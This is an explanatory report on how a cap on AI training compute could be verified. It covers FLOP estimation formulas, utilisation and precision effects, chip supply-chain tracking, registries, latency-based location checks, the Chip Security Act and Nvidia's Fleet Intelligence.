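# Verifying limits on AI training compute when software can multiply what the hardware achieves

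## What a compute cap limits, and how software changes what it allows

A compute cap is a binding limit on the amount of calculation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or on the amount of computing hardware that a company or state may hold. Researchers have proposed such caps to slow or contain the most capable AI systems. Under most proposals, inspectors would check compliance by counting AI chips, tracking them from the factory and monitoring the data centres where they run. But a model's capability also depends on software. Better software, which often leaves no physical trace, gets more out of the same chips, so the capability that a fixed cap allows can rise from year to year while the hardware stays the same.

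### What training compute measures

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts step by step as it works through data. Each step is simple arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Engineers call one such calculation a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model, and for the largest models it reaches figures like 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip or group of chips performs each second. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed.

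Regulators care about this number because of scaling laws, which are observed relationships between training compute and a model's errors. When developers increase compute along with model size and the amount of data, the model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. They may be right, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that this scoring often measures what people care about, since the answer to a sum is either correct or not. Compute therefore predicts a model's general level of ability fairly well, but not whether it will have a particular skill.

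*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models with high compute raise few concerns and some with low compute could raise serious ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that more compute in initial training still makes models better, but that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply afterward, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. Training compute is therefore less closely linked to capability than it used to be, but the link is still strong enough for a regulator to use.

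### Why compute attracts regulators

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for focusing on compute because chips are physical objects that a government can restrict, while the other inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, usually in large data centres, so it is easier to detect than writing code. Compute can also be measured. A single company, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification scheme would need the agreement of relatively few firms.

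A compute cap also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it begins, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Frontier runs cost many millions of dollars, so a high enough cap doesn't affect universities and small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. This growth has pushed the largest runs into increasingly large and conspicuous facilities.

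### Caps on a run, caps on capacity, and thresholds

People use "compute limit" for several rules, and the differences matter for verification. A cap on a training run sets a maximum number of FLOP for any one model. A cap on capacity restricts the FLOP/s, or the number of chips, that one actor may hold. A compute threshold imposes duties on a developer who crosses it, such as reporting the model or testing it for dangerous abilities, but need not prohibit anything.

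To enforce a cap on the compute used in a training run, a verifier has to know what the chips did. A cap on computing capacity is simpler to verify, because the verifier only needs to know how many chips there are and how fast they can run. But it doesn't limit how long they run, so a small cluster can reach any total given enough time.

A pending US export rule shows the sizes involved. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* (2026) reports that the US government plans to require licences for, but not ban, shipping AI chips to foreign data centres that can offer more than a set capacity to customers from China and other restricted countries. The capacity threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value.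 With 16-bit values, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A data centre exactly at the threshold would need a little over four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, and one ten times as large would need about five months. Real clusters run below full speed, so they would take longer.

### The rules that exist

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, but President Trump revoked it on entering office. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Under the European Union's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties to evaluate the model and report incidents. California's SB 53, a law on transparency at frontier developers, sets its threshold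 at 10^26 FLOP, as does New York's RAISE Act. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan attack on the AI company Anthropic, compares these figures with an estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for today's frontier models. The estimate comes without a derivation and deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, a cap at California's figure would limit the largest training runs to about a tenth of their present compute.

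Neither the European nor the Californian rule is a cap, and both rely on developers to add up the operations themselves and report the total to the authorities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that such self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Developers and regulators also lack a shared standard for what to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data, and leave out trial runs and later refinement. The EU counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer could therefore honestly report two quite different totals for the same model.

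A reporting rule can still work despite that kind of imprecision. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends compute as an initial filter, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats it as a trigger for closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating the figure. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer fills in some forms. Turning the threshold into a cap requires the same proxy to be much more accurate, because a cap in the wrong place either forbids harmless work or allows the systems it was meant to stop.

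### Calls to slow down in 2026

There was still no binding international compute cap at the start of December 2026, but how to verify one had become a practical question. In an open letter that summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive. In September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown within days and that Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. Amodei does not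 favour compute caps. He would rather have an agency block models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026).

Diplomacy has produced little on compute. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration by several governments and AI companies, is non-binding, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the American and Chinese governments among those that have not signed.

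Verification would matter even for measures much milder than a cap. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost every pacing proposal short of switching off the chips depends on audited reports of how companies use their compute. Otherwise a company could agree to a restriction and do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

### Effective compute

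All these rules count operations, while the people who write them worry about capability. Effective compute connects the two:

E = F × A

F is physical compute, the FLOP that the chips perform. A is algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets per operation, as a multiple of what the methods of a reference year delivered. E is then the number of operations a developer would have needed in the reference year to train an equally capable model.

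Suppose that a treaty caps every training run at 10^26 FLOP. In the reference year A equals 1 by definition, so a run at the cap has an effective compute of 10^26. Now let A rise to 4. That would take eighteen months at the pace of one estimate, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites, of a doubling every nine months. A developer who stays exactly at the cap now reaches

E = 10^26 × 4 = 4 × 10^26,

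which in the reference year would have taken a run four times over the limit. The sum also works in reverse. To match the best model that the treaty originally allowed, a developer now needs only 10^26 / 4 = 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Once A passes 10, the same capability costs less than 10^25 FLOP and falls below even the European threshold.

A single value for A is a simplification, because a new method may help a great deal with one task and hardly at all with another. The formula is still useful because it separates two factors that behave differently. F comes from machines that stand in a building and draw power, and it has every property that makes compute attractive to regulators. A comes from ideas and code, which researchers can publish, take to a new employer, or steal.

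### Four ways in which software multiplies a limit

Software can raise F, raise A, or move part of the work to where nobody counts it. In practice it does this by four routes, each with different implications for inspectors who count hardware.

A developer can get more operations from the same chips by changing the software. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and the run's utilisation, the share of peak speed it achieves, depends heavily on how well engineers have written the software. Engineers can also switch to a number format with fewer bits per value, which lets many chips perform more operations per second. Either change raises the F that a developer can lawfully reach under a cap on capacity. The permitted F does not change under a cap on a run, but an inspector who infers operations from the number of chips may now underestimate them.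 Inspectors who know the number and type of the chips can put an upper bound on this effect, because software cannot make a chip exceed its peak speed.

More chips can also join a single run. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, which has tended to keep them at one site. Low-communication training, in which separate clusters exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, relaxes that requirement, so several modest facilities can do the work of a large one. A complete count of an actor's chips would include all these clusters but would not reveal that they were training the same model.

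Better methods can raise the capability per operation, which increases A. Counting chips cannot detect this, because the same chips running for the same hours on the same electricity can produce a better model. More elaborate instruments have the same limitation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, but acknowledges that these devices cannot verify what the chips are computing.

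Finally, a developer can benefit from compute used outside the counted run. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, using the results of operations that someone else may have performed, perhaps in another country. Generating artificial training data has a similar effect when the rules count only the final run, and so does giving a finished model more time to compute each answer. A hardware count may include the chips that did this work, but it cannot show which model benefited.

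## From a chip count to a ceiling on training operations

A cap on a training run limits the number of operations, which an inspector can't determine from a chip count alone. Two formulas can give that number. One uses the chips and how long they ran, and the other uses the size of the model and the amount of data. A developer reporting honestly can use either. An inspector who doubts the developer's word depends mainly on the hardware formula, and software can change two of its four terms.

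### The two formulas

The hardware formula is

C = N × H × L × U

Training compute is C = N × H × L × U, where C is in FLOP, N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, L is the length of the run in seconds, and U is utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends this method to regulators because it works for any training technique and does not require a developer to reveal how its model is built.

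The parameter formula is

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each piece of data), not the number of chips as before. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run.

The 6 is the sum of 2 operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model reads a token and predicts the next one. The computer multiplies each parameter by one incoming value and adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to correct the error in the prediction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this takes two calculations for each layer of the model. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the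 correction can pass back to the previous layer. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which makes 4 for the backward pass.

The formula leaves out the computation for updating the parameters, which takes little compute because it happens only once per large batch of data. It also leaves out some of the computation for relating the tokens in a text to one another, which increases with the length of the text.

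Both formulas count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chip makers usually do. Epoch AI warns that some researchers and measuring tools count the pair as one. Unless a treaty specifies which convention to use, its parties could disagree by a factor of two over the number of operations.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough about its language model Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to try both formulas. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama Team reports 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives

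C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* compares this with a detailed calculation that includes the extra work on long texts, which made up about 5% of the training. The detailed figure is 4.06 × 10^25 operations, only about 6% from the simple estimate.

For the hardware formula, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's technical summary of the model family, lists 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for the 405B model. Chip-hours are N and L already multiplied together. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format that Meta used, and the Llama Team reports utilisation between 38% and 43%. At 40%,

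C = (30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Across the reported range of utilisation, the result is 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% to 25% above the simple parameter estimate. This is close agreement for two methods that share almost no inputs. Chip failures explain little of the gap, since *Training Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate that failures during the run lowered utilisation by about 1%. The chip-hours may also include later refinement of the model, which the count of 15.6 trillion tokens leaves out.

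### Raising utilisation

*Training Compute Thresholds* gives a typical utilisation of 20% to 60% for language models, while Epoch AI gives around 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips.

Engineers can cut the time that chips spend waiting by scheduling the work better. Llama 3.1 405B is too large for one chip, so Meta divided its layers among groups of chips that work like stations on an assembly line. Later stations stand idle until the first results reach them, and earlier ones run out of work before the end. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives idle time relative to working time as

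(PP − 1) / (V × M)

where PP is the number of stations, V is the number of separate blocks of layers at each station, and M is the number of small batches that pass along the line. With four stations, ten batches and one block of layers each, the ratio is 3/10, or 30%. If engineers give each station two smaller blocks, the ratio falls to 3/20, or 15%. They have halved the idle time by rearranging the same work on the same chips. Meta's engineers also rewrote the software that carries messages between chips and moved work away from the busiest stations.

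Gains of this kind have been gradual. Epoch AI finds only a slight upward trend among the 22 models for which it has estimates. The older figures it collected include utilisation of about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. Larger clusters may offset part of the improvement, because more chips have to stay synchronised. Meta achieved 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, and utilisation dropped to 38% when the training texts became very long.

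*Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, from the chip's manufacturer, Nvidia, reports higher utilisation for the same model, at 55% on 576 H100s in a 16-bit format and 54% on 2,304. The test lasts only 50 training steps and uses far fewer chips than Meta used, so better software probably accounts for only part of the difference.

Utilisation also has two definitions, and a verifier has to choose one. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The chips perform these repeated operations, but the parameter formula does not include them. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for modelling machine-learning hardware, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips in which utilisation was 57.8% of peak counting every operation, but 46.2% counting only those the model needed. Under a cap that counted every operation, the run would count as using 25%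 more compute than under a cap that counted only the necessary ones.

### Shorter numbers

A shorter number format raises H, and halving the number of bits usually doubles it. An H100 goes from 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, to 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format.

In practice the gain is smaller. On 576 H100s, Nvidia measured 117,964 tokens per second in BF16 and 187,671 in FP8, about 1.6 times as many. Utilisation fell from 55% to 44%, probably because the arithmetic sped up more than the memory and network did, so the chips spent a larger share of their time waiting. Even so, training on a trillion tokens would take 62 days instead of 98.

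Shorter number formats store each value less exactly, and the rounding errors can disrupt training. For this reason, Meta kept some running totals in 32 bits when training Llama 3. In 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds* described 16 bits as the industry standard, based on public information, and FP8 as promising. Unlike the H100, newer Nvidia chips can also calculate in 4-bit formats. An inspector who wants a safe ceiling for those chips has to use their 4-bit speed, whether or not developers can train a leading model that way.

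### Sparse models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. If a model has 400 billion parameters but activates 40 billion for each token, training it on a given amount of text takes about a tenth of the operations that a fully active model of the same size would need. The chips run no faster, so the ceiling on operations stays the same, and any extra capability belongs in A, the algorithmic efficiency term.

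Finer sparsity does affect the hardware formula. Nvidia's version sets half the parameters in each small block to zero, a pattern its chips are built to exploit. Data sheets often list a separate, higher peak speed for this mode. Epoch AI's 2022 guide considered that figure relevant only to running finished models, but *Training Compute Thresholds* says the mode can also be used for training and recommends that verifiers put the matching peak speed into the formula. An inspector who uses the wrong figure could therefore misjudge the ceiling by a large factor, even if no developer is cheating.

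### Full speed as an upper bound

All these techniques run into the same limit. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and the chip's circuits fix its peak speed in each format. If H_max is the peak in the fastest format the chip supports, then

C ≤ N × H_max × L.

An inspector can calculate this limit without seeing any code. A developer who starts at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from perfect utilisation and a factor of 2 from FP8, for a total factor of 5. A developer who starts at 20% can gain a factor of 10. Companies have already achieved some of this gain. Meta's main training configuration achieved about 400 trillion FLOP/s per H100, and Nvidia's FP8 test works out at about 860 trillion. The chip's FP8 peak is 1,979 trillion, so software can improve on Nvidia's result by at most a factor of 2.3.

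The table gives the arithmetic for two clusters running for 365 days. Sixteen H100s would fill two of the eight-chip servers Meta used, and 750 H100s have a combined TPP of about 12 million, the figure in the planned US export rule.

| Cluster | 16-bit at 40% utilisation | 16-bit at peak | FP8 at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 750 H100s | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

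Even perfect software could not take the small cluster of sixteen H100s past 10^24 FLOP in a year, a hundredth of a 10^26 cap. That is still enough to train a substantial model by the standards of a few years ago. Chinchilla, a language model that Google's DeepMind published in 2022, took 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP according to *MLSYSIM*. Sixteen H100s would need about three years to do that at 40% utilisation.

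At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, the larger cluster of 750 H100s performs just under 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is the European threshold. At the per-chip speed in Nvidia's FP8 test, the same chips perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. An inspector who counted 750 chips and assumed ordinary 16-bit training would wrongly conclude that no model trained on that cluster could have crossed the threshold.

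The bound is much better evidence that a developer stayed under a cap than that it exceeded one. Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours would allow 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.2 × 10^26 in FP8. Both figures exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP, although the actual run used less than half the cap. For large developers, the inspector therefore also needs evidence of the number format and the utilisation.

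The choice of L also matters. Frontier runs usually take two to four months, and *Training Compute Thresholds* cites a view that they are unlikely ever to exceed a year. A developer under a strict cap on chips would have more reason than usual to accept a longer run.

### Why the unit matters

An H100 runs twice as fast in FP8 as in a 16-bit format, but its TPP rating stays at about 15,800 because TPP multiplies speed in TFLOP/s by the number of bits (989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8). The limit of 12 million TPP therefore allows 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 1.5 × 10^18 at 8 bits and, on chips that fully support 4-bit formats, 3 × 10^18 at 4 bits.

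A limit in TPP is therefore close to a limit on the number of chips of a given type, which is convenient for customs officers. It does not limit the operations in a training run, because a developer can switch from 16 bits to 8 and perform up to twice as many in the same time without changing the chips' TPP. A cap on the run's total FLOP does limit them, since the faster format only lets the developer reach the cap sooner. A capacity limit in FLOP/s falls between the two and means little unless it specifies the format in which inspectors rate the chips.

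For training, it seems better to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends this on the grounds that a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16 bits. If so, weighting operations by bits would make the 16-bit run look half as large, even though the resulting model is nearly as good. The performance gap may not stay this small all the way down to 4 bits, where rounding is much coarser.

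### How far the estimates disagree

Llama 3.1 is a favourable case because Meta disclosed nearly everything the formulas need. When Epoch AI compared the two methods for a few models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports a maximum difference of about a factor of 2, including cases where researchers had to guess some inputs, and an average of about 1.4 across 23 models.

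For a reporting threshold, *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests treating the two compute figures as evidence of non-compliance only when they are implausibly far apart, by more than a factor of 10. A cap needs a much smaller tolerance. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and inspectors accept differences of up to a factor of 2 as normal. A developer could then perform 2 × 10^26 operations, report half of them through the parameter formula, and stay within the accepted error. The regulator could set a working limit of 5 × 10^25 so that even a run with twice the reported compute stays legal, but honest developers would then lose half the compute the treaty allows them.

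How the estimates are combined can make this worse. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends their harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. Suppose a run uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the hardware records are accurate, but the developer understates the number of tokens, so the parameter formula gives 6 × 10^25. The harmonic mean is 8 × 10^25, well below the cap. That may be acceptable when both figures come from people trying to be accurate. For enforcing a cap, it would be safer to use the larger estimate until the developer explains the difference.

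Better records would narrow the margin. *Training Compute Thresholds* asks developers to keep utilisation logs for the whole run but would let them submit totals and averages, because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. However, when two programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure how much of its capacity each one used. Inspectors can also compare the figures with a facility's power draw. They also need a rule for which stages of development count towards the total.

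### Is peak speed the right measure?

A reasonable objection is that peak speed is a poor measure of the useful work a chip can do. Two clusters with the same peak speed may perform very differently if one has faster memory or better connections between its chips. A rule based on peak speed treats them alike, and it also treats a university that gets 15% of peak speed from its chips the same as a company that gets 50%.

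This criticism is right about peak speed as an estimate. It matters much less when peak speed is used as a ceiling, because slow memory and poor networks only lower the real figure, so the error is to overstate what a developer could have done. A verifier should prefer that to understating it, although it makes the rule stricter than necessary for people with poor equipment or little engineering help.

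The objection is stronger for unusual chips. Some new designs keep all their memory on the chip or build the structure of one kind of model into the circuits, and an operation on such a chip may not correspond to one on an H100. Changes to the models cause a similar problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on single bits, and suggests that the 6 in the parameter formula might fall to as little as 0.16. That number is converted from an energy saving, so it is rough at best. But a developer who trained a strong model this way could truthfully report very few floating-point operations. To keep the ceiling valid, inspectors would have to rate each type of chip by its fastest operation that is useful for training, floating-point or not.

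## Tracking chips from the factory to the data centre

Inspectors calculate the maximum compute available for a training run from the number of chips, so their figure will be too low if they don't know about some of them. They could search for hidden data centres, or track every chip from the factory and see which ones go missing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips, because few companies make them and a secret data centre may be hard to find. They also expect developers to link many smaller sites into one training run, in which case finding the largest buildings would not be enough.

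### Where chips can be counted

Only a few companies handle an AI chip before it reaches a customer. A factory prints the processor's circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one part, which is usually called a "chip". Server makers then install the chip in a server for a data centre.

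| Step | Main firms | What inspectors can count |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC; SMIC for many Huawei chips | Wafers and working processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE and Amkor | Finished chips |
| Sale or delivery | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei; Google and Amazon for their own designs | Chips by model and buyer |
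| Installation | Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro; cloud companies | Chips in each server and building |
| Resale | Distributors, brokers, smaller cloud companies | Transfers between owners |
| Disposal | Owners and recyclers | Chips destroyed under supervision |

The first three steps are the easiest to monitor. Inspectors would need access to a limited number of plants, and the companies already keep careful records of their output because they charge for it. After the sale, chips spread to many more owners and countries.

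Packaging plants are probably the best single place to count chips, because they produce finished parts, which leave much less to guess than wafers do. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100, but some of them don't work, and outsiders rarely know how many. If inspectors assume that 70% work when 80% do, they expect 42 good processors per wafer when there are actually 48, and one in eight goes uncounted.

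Memory shipments provide a second check on chip counts. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory uses five stacks. If memory makers ship 5 million stacks for these chips and the packaging plants report only 900,000 chips, then half a million stacks are missing, enough for another 100,000 chips. Hiding those chips would require falsifying records at two companies, often in different countries.

China is building a separate supply chain, so monitors at TSMC and the Korean memory plants would miss part of the world's output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories too.

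Factory counts also miss chips sold before the treaty began, so inspectors need an opening inventory of those. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, points out that if no new chip can escape monitoring, inspectors need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement starts. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) Inspectors also need to supervise disposal. If owners could write off 1% of 20 million chips a year as scrap without proof, 200,000 could disappear annually.

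### Identifiers and a registry

A verifier needs a registry to follow individual chips. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier and records the identifier, the model and the first buyer in a database that the verifier can read. The seller and the buyer both confirm the transfer at each sale. An entry closes only when someone witnesses the chip's destruction.

A registry records who should have each chip. If a chip is missing or in the wrong place, the verifier can look up who was last responsible for it. Export controls don't provide such a record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the American rules depend on someone being able to check the final user and detect diversion through other countries, but contain no means of doing either.

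But smuggling can make the registry's entries inaccurate. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. The registry would still list the shell company as the owner. Printed serial numbers would not help much, because smugglers can replace the labels. A secret digital key inside the chip is harder to copy, and it lets the chip prove its identity electronically.

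### Counting on site

Inspectors can check the registry against the actual chips. In the low-tech version that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none are removed. Governments could start this immediately because it requires no new technology, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

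Inspectors need not check every chip. Suppose an owner has declared 100,000 chips at one site and 1% of them are missing. If inspectors pick n entries from the registry at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that they find nothing wrong is about

0.99^n.

With 300 checks, inspectors would discover the problem about 95% of the time. But a sample drawn from the registry can't reveal chips that the owner never declared, so inspectors have to search the building for those.

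The verifier can fit server cabinets with numbered seals that break if someone opens the door between visits. Seals suit equipment that nobody needs to touch, but hardware in a large cluster fails so often that technicians would be breaking seals all day. Cameras at the exits, and a rule that every failed chip goes into a locked store, would probably work better.

Governments are unlikely to accept a chip seller's count of its own customer's chips as independent verification, even though the count may be accurate. Nvidia already checks customers' sites after delivery, and its chief executive said in November that the company had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company under investigation for suspected diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports this, along with Megaspeed's denial of any wrongdoing.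 The US Commerce Department still added Megaspeed to its export blacklist on 23 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Timing a chip's replies

A location check lets a verifier monitor chips without visiting them. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored in the hardware, and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which establishes that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server cannot be more than

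d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between question and answer. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 kilometres of distance.

Suppose a company has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in that city sends the chip a message and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, in southern China, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer. Using several servers in different cities can narrow down the chip's location.

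The method therefore gives good evidence that a chip is not in a forbidden country if the chip replies quickly. A slow reply proves little, because if network congestion raises the reply time of the same chip in Kuala Lumpur to 30 milliseconds, the formula allows any distance up to 4,500 kilometres, a range that includes Shenzhen. So the verifier has to repeat the test and use the fastest reply. A chip that never replies could be in China, in storage or broken, and someone has to check in person.

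Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the main weakness in location checks. A state that extracts the key can put it in an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur and run the chip in Shenzhen. The computer gives correct answers at the right speed, so the server records the chip as being in Kuala Lumpur. Scher and Thiergart expect that location checks will need chips with better protection against tampering, which would leave millions of older chips to be checked by physical inspection.

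### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering requiring chipmakers to do some of this tracking. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports. Senators then added a companion version to their annual defence bill, according to a legal advisory on Mondaq. House Democratic leaders want it in the final bill, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has not endorsed it. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still described the act as one of several bills under consideration.

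Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says the Commerce Department would have to put location verification in place and chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of its statement in *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea, citing Bloomberg, reports that the committee's version does not force companies to build tracking technology into their chips, accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms, and would allow the commerce secretary to waive some of the rules.

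Both descriptions could be accurate if the Act requires verification but leaves the method open. The choice of method would matter a lot for a compute cap, since a customer's signed statement and a timed reply from the chip are very different kinds of evidence. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated revised wording in November, so the requirements may change again. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to write the detailed reporting rules.

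### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia is acting before the law requires it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips during US government audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs.

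To use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs a small program that collects data about the chips in its servers and sends it to an Nvidia service. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* explains that the tool can also confirm cryptographically that a GPU is running approved firmware, the basic software built into the hardware. The tool works on three generations of Nvidia chips, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the cryptographic check covers only the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes the H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation. The exclusion looks more like a product design choice than a technical limit, because Transformer reports successful demonstrations of signed identity on H100s.

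Nvidia's monitoring software has obvious gaps as a treaty instrument. Customers control the program, and Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from all of them. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs expected little effect on smuggling because operators could decline to take part. The new requirement addresses that objection for foreign neoclouds. But TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* notes that Nvidia has announced no penalties for those that refuse, and TecnoAndroid found no starting date or description of how audits will verify locations.

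The tool also covers little of the world's AI computing power. Even if all 100,000 GPUs were recent models, each worth two or three H100s, they would make up only about 1% of the total at the end of 2025. The companies most likely to divert chips are also the least likely to have installed the tool voluntarily.

### How much of the stock has a known owner

Because there is no registry, the best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which pieces them together from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner. These figures are in H100-equivalents, so they measure computing power rather than the number of physical chips. One Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

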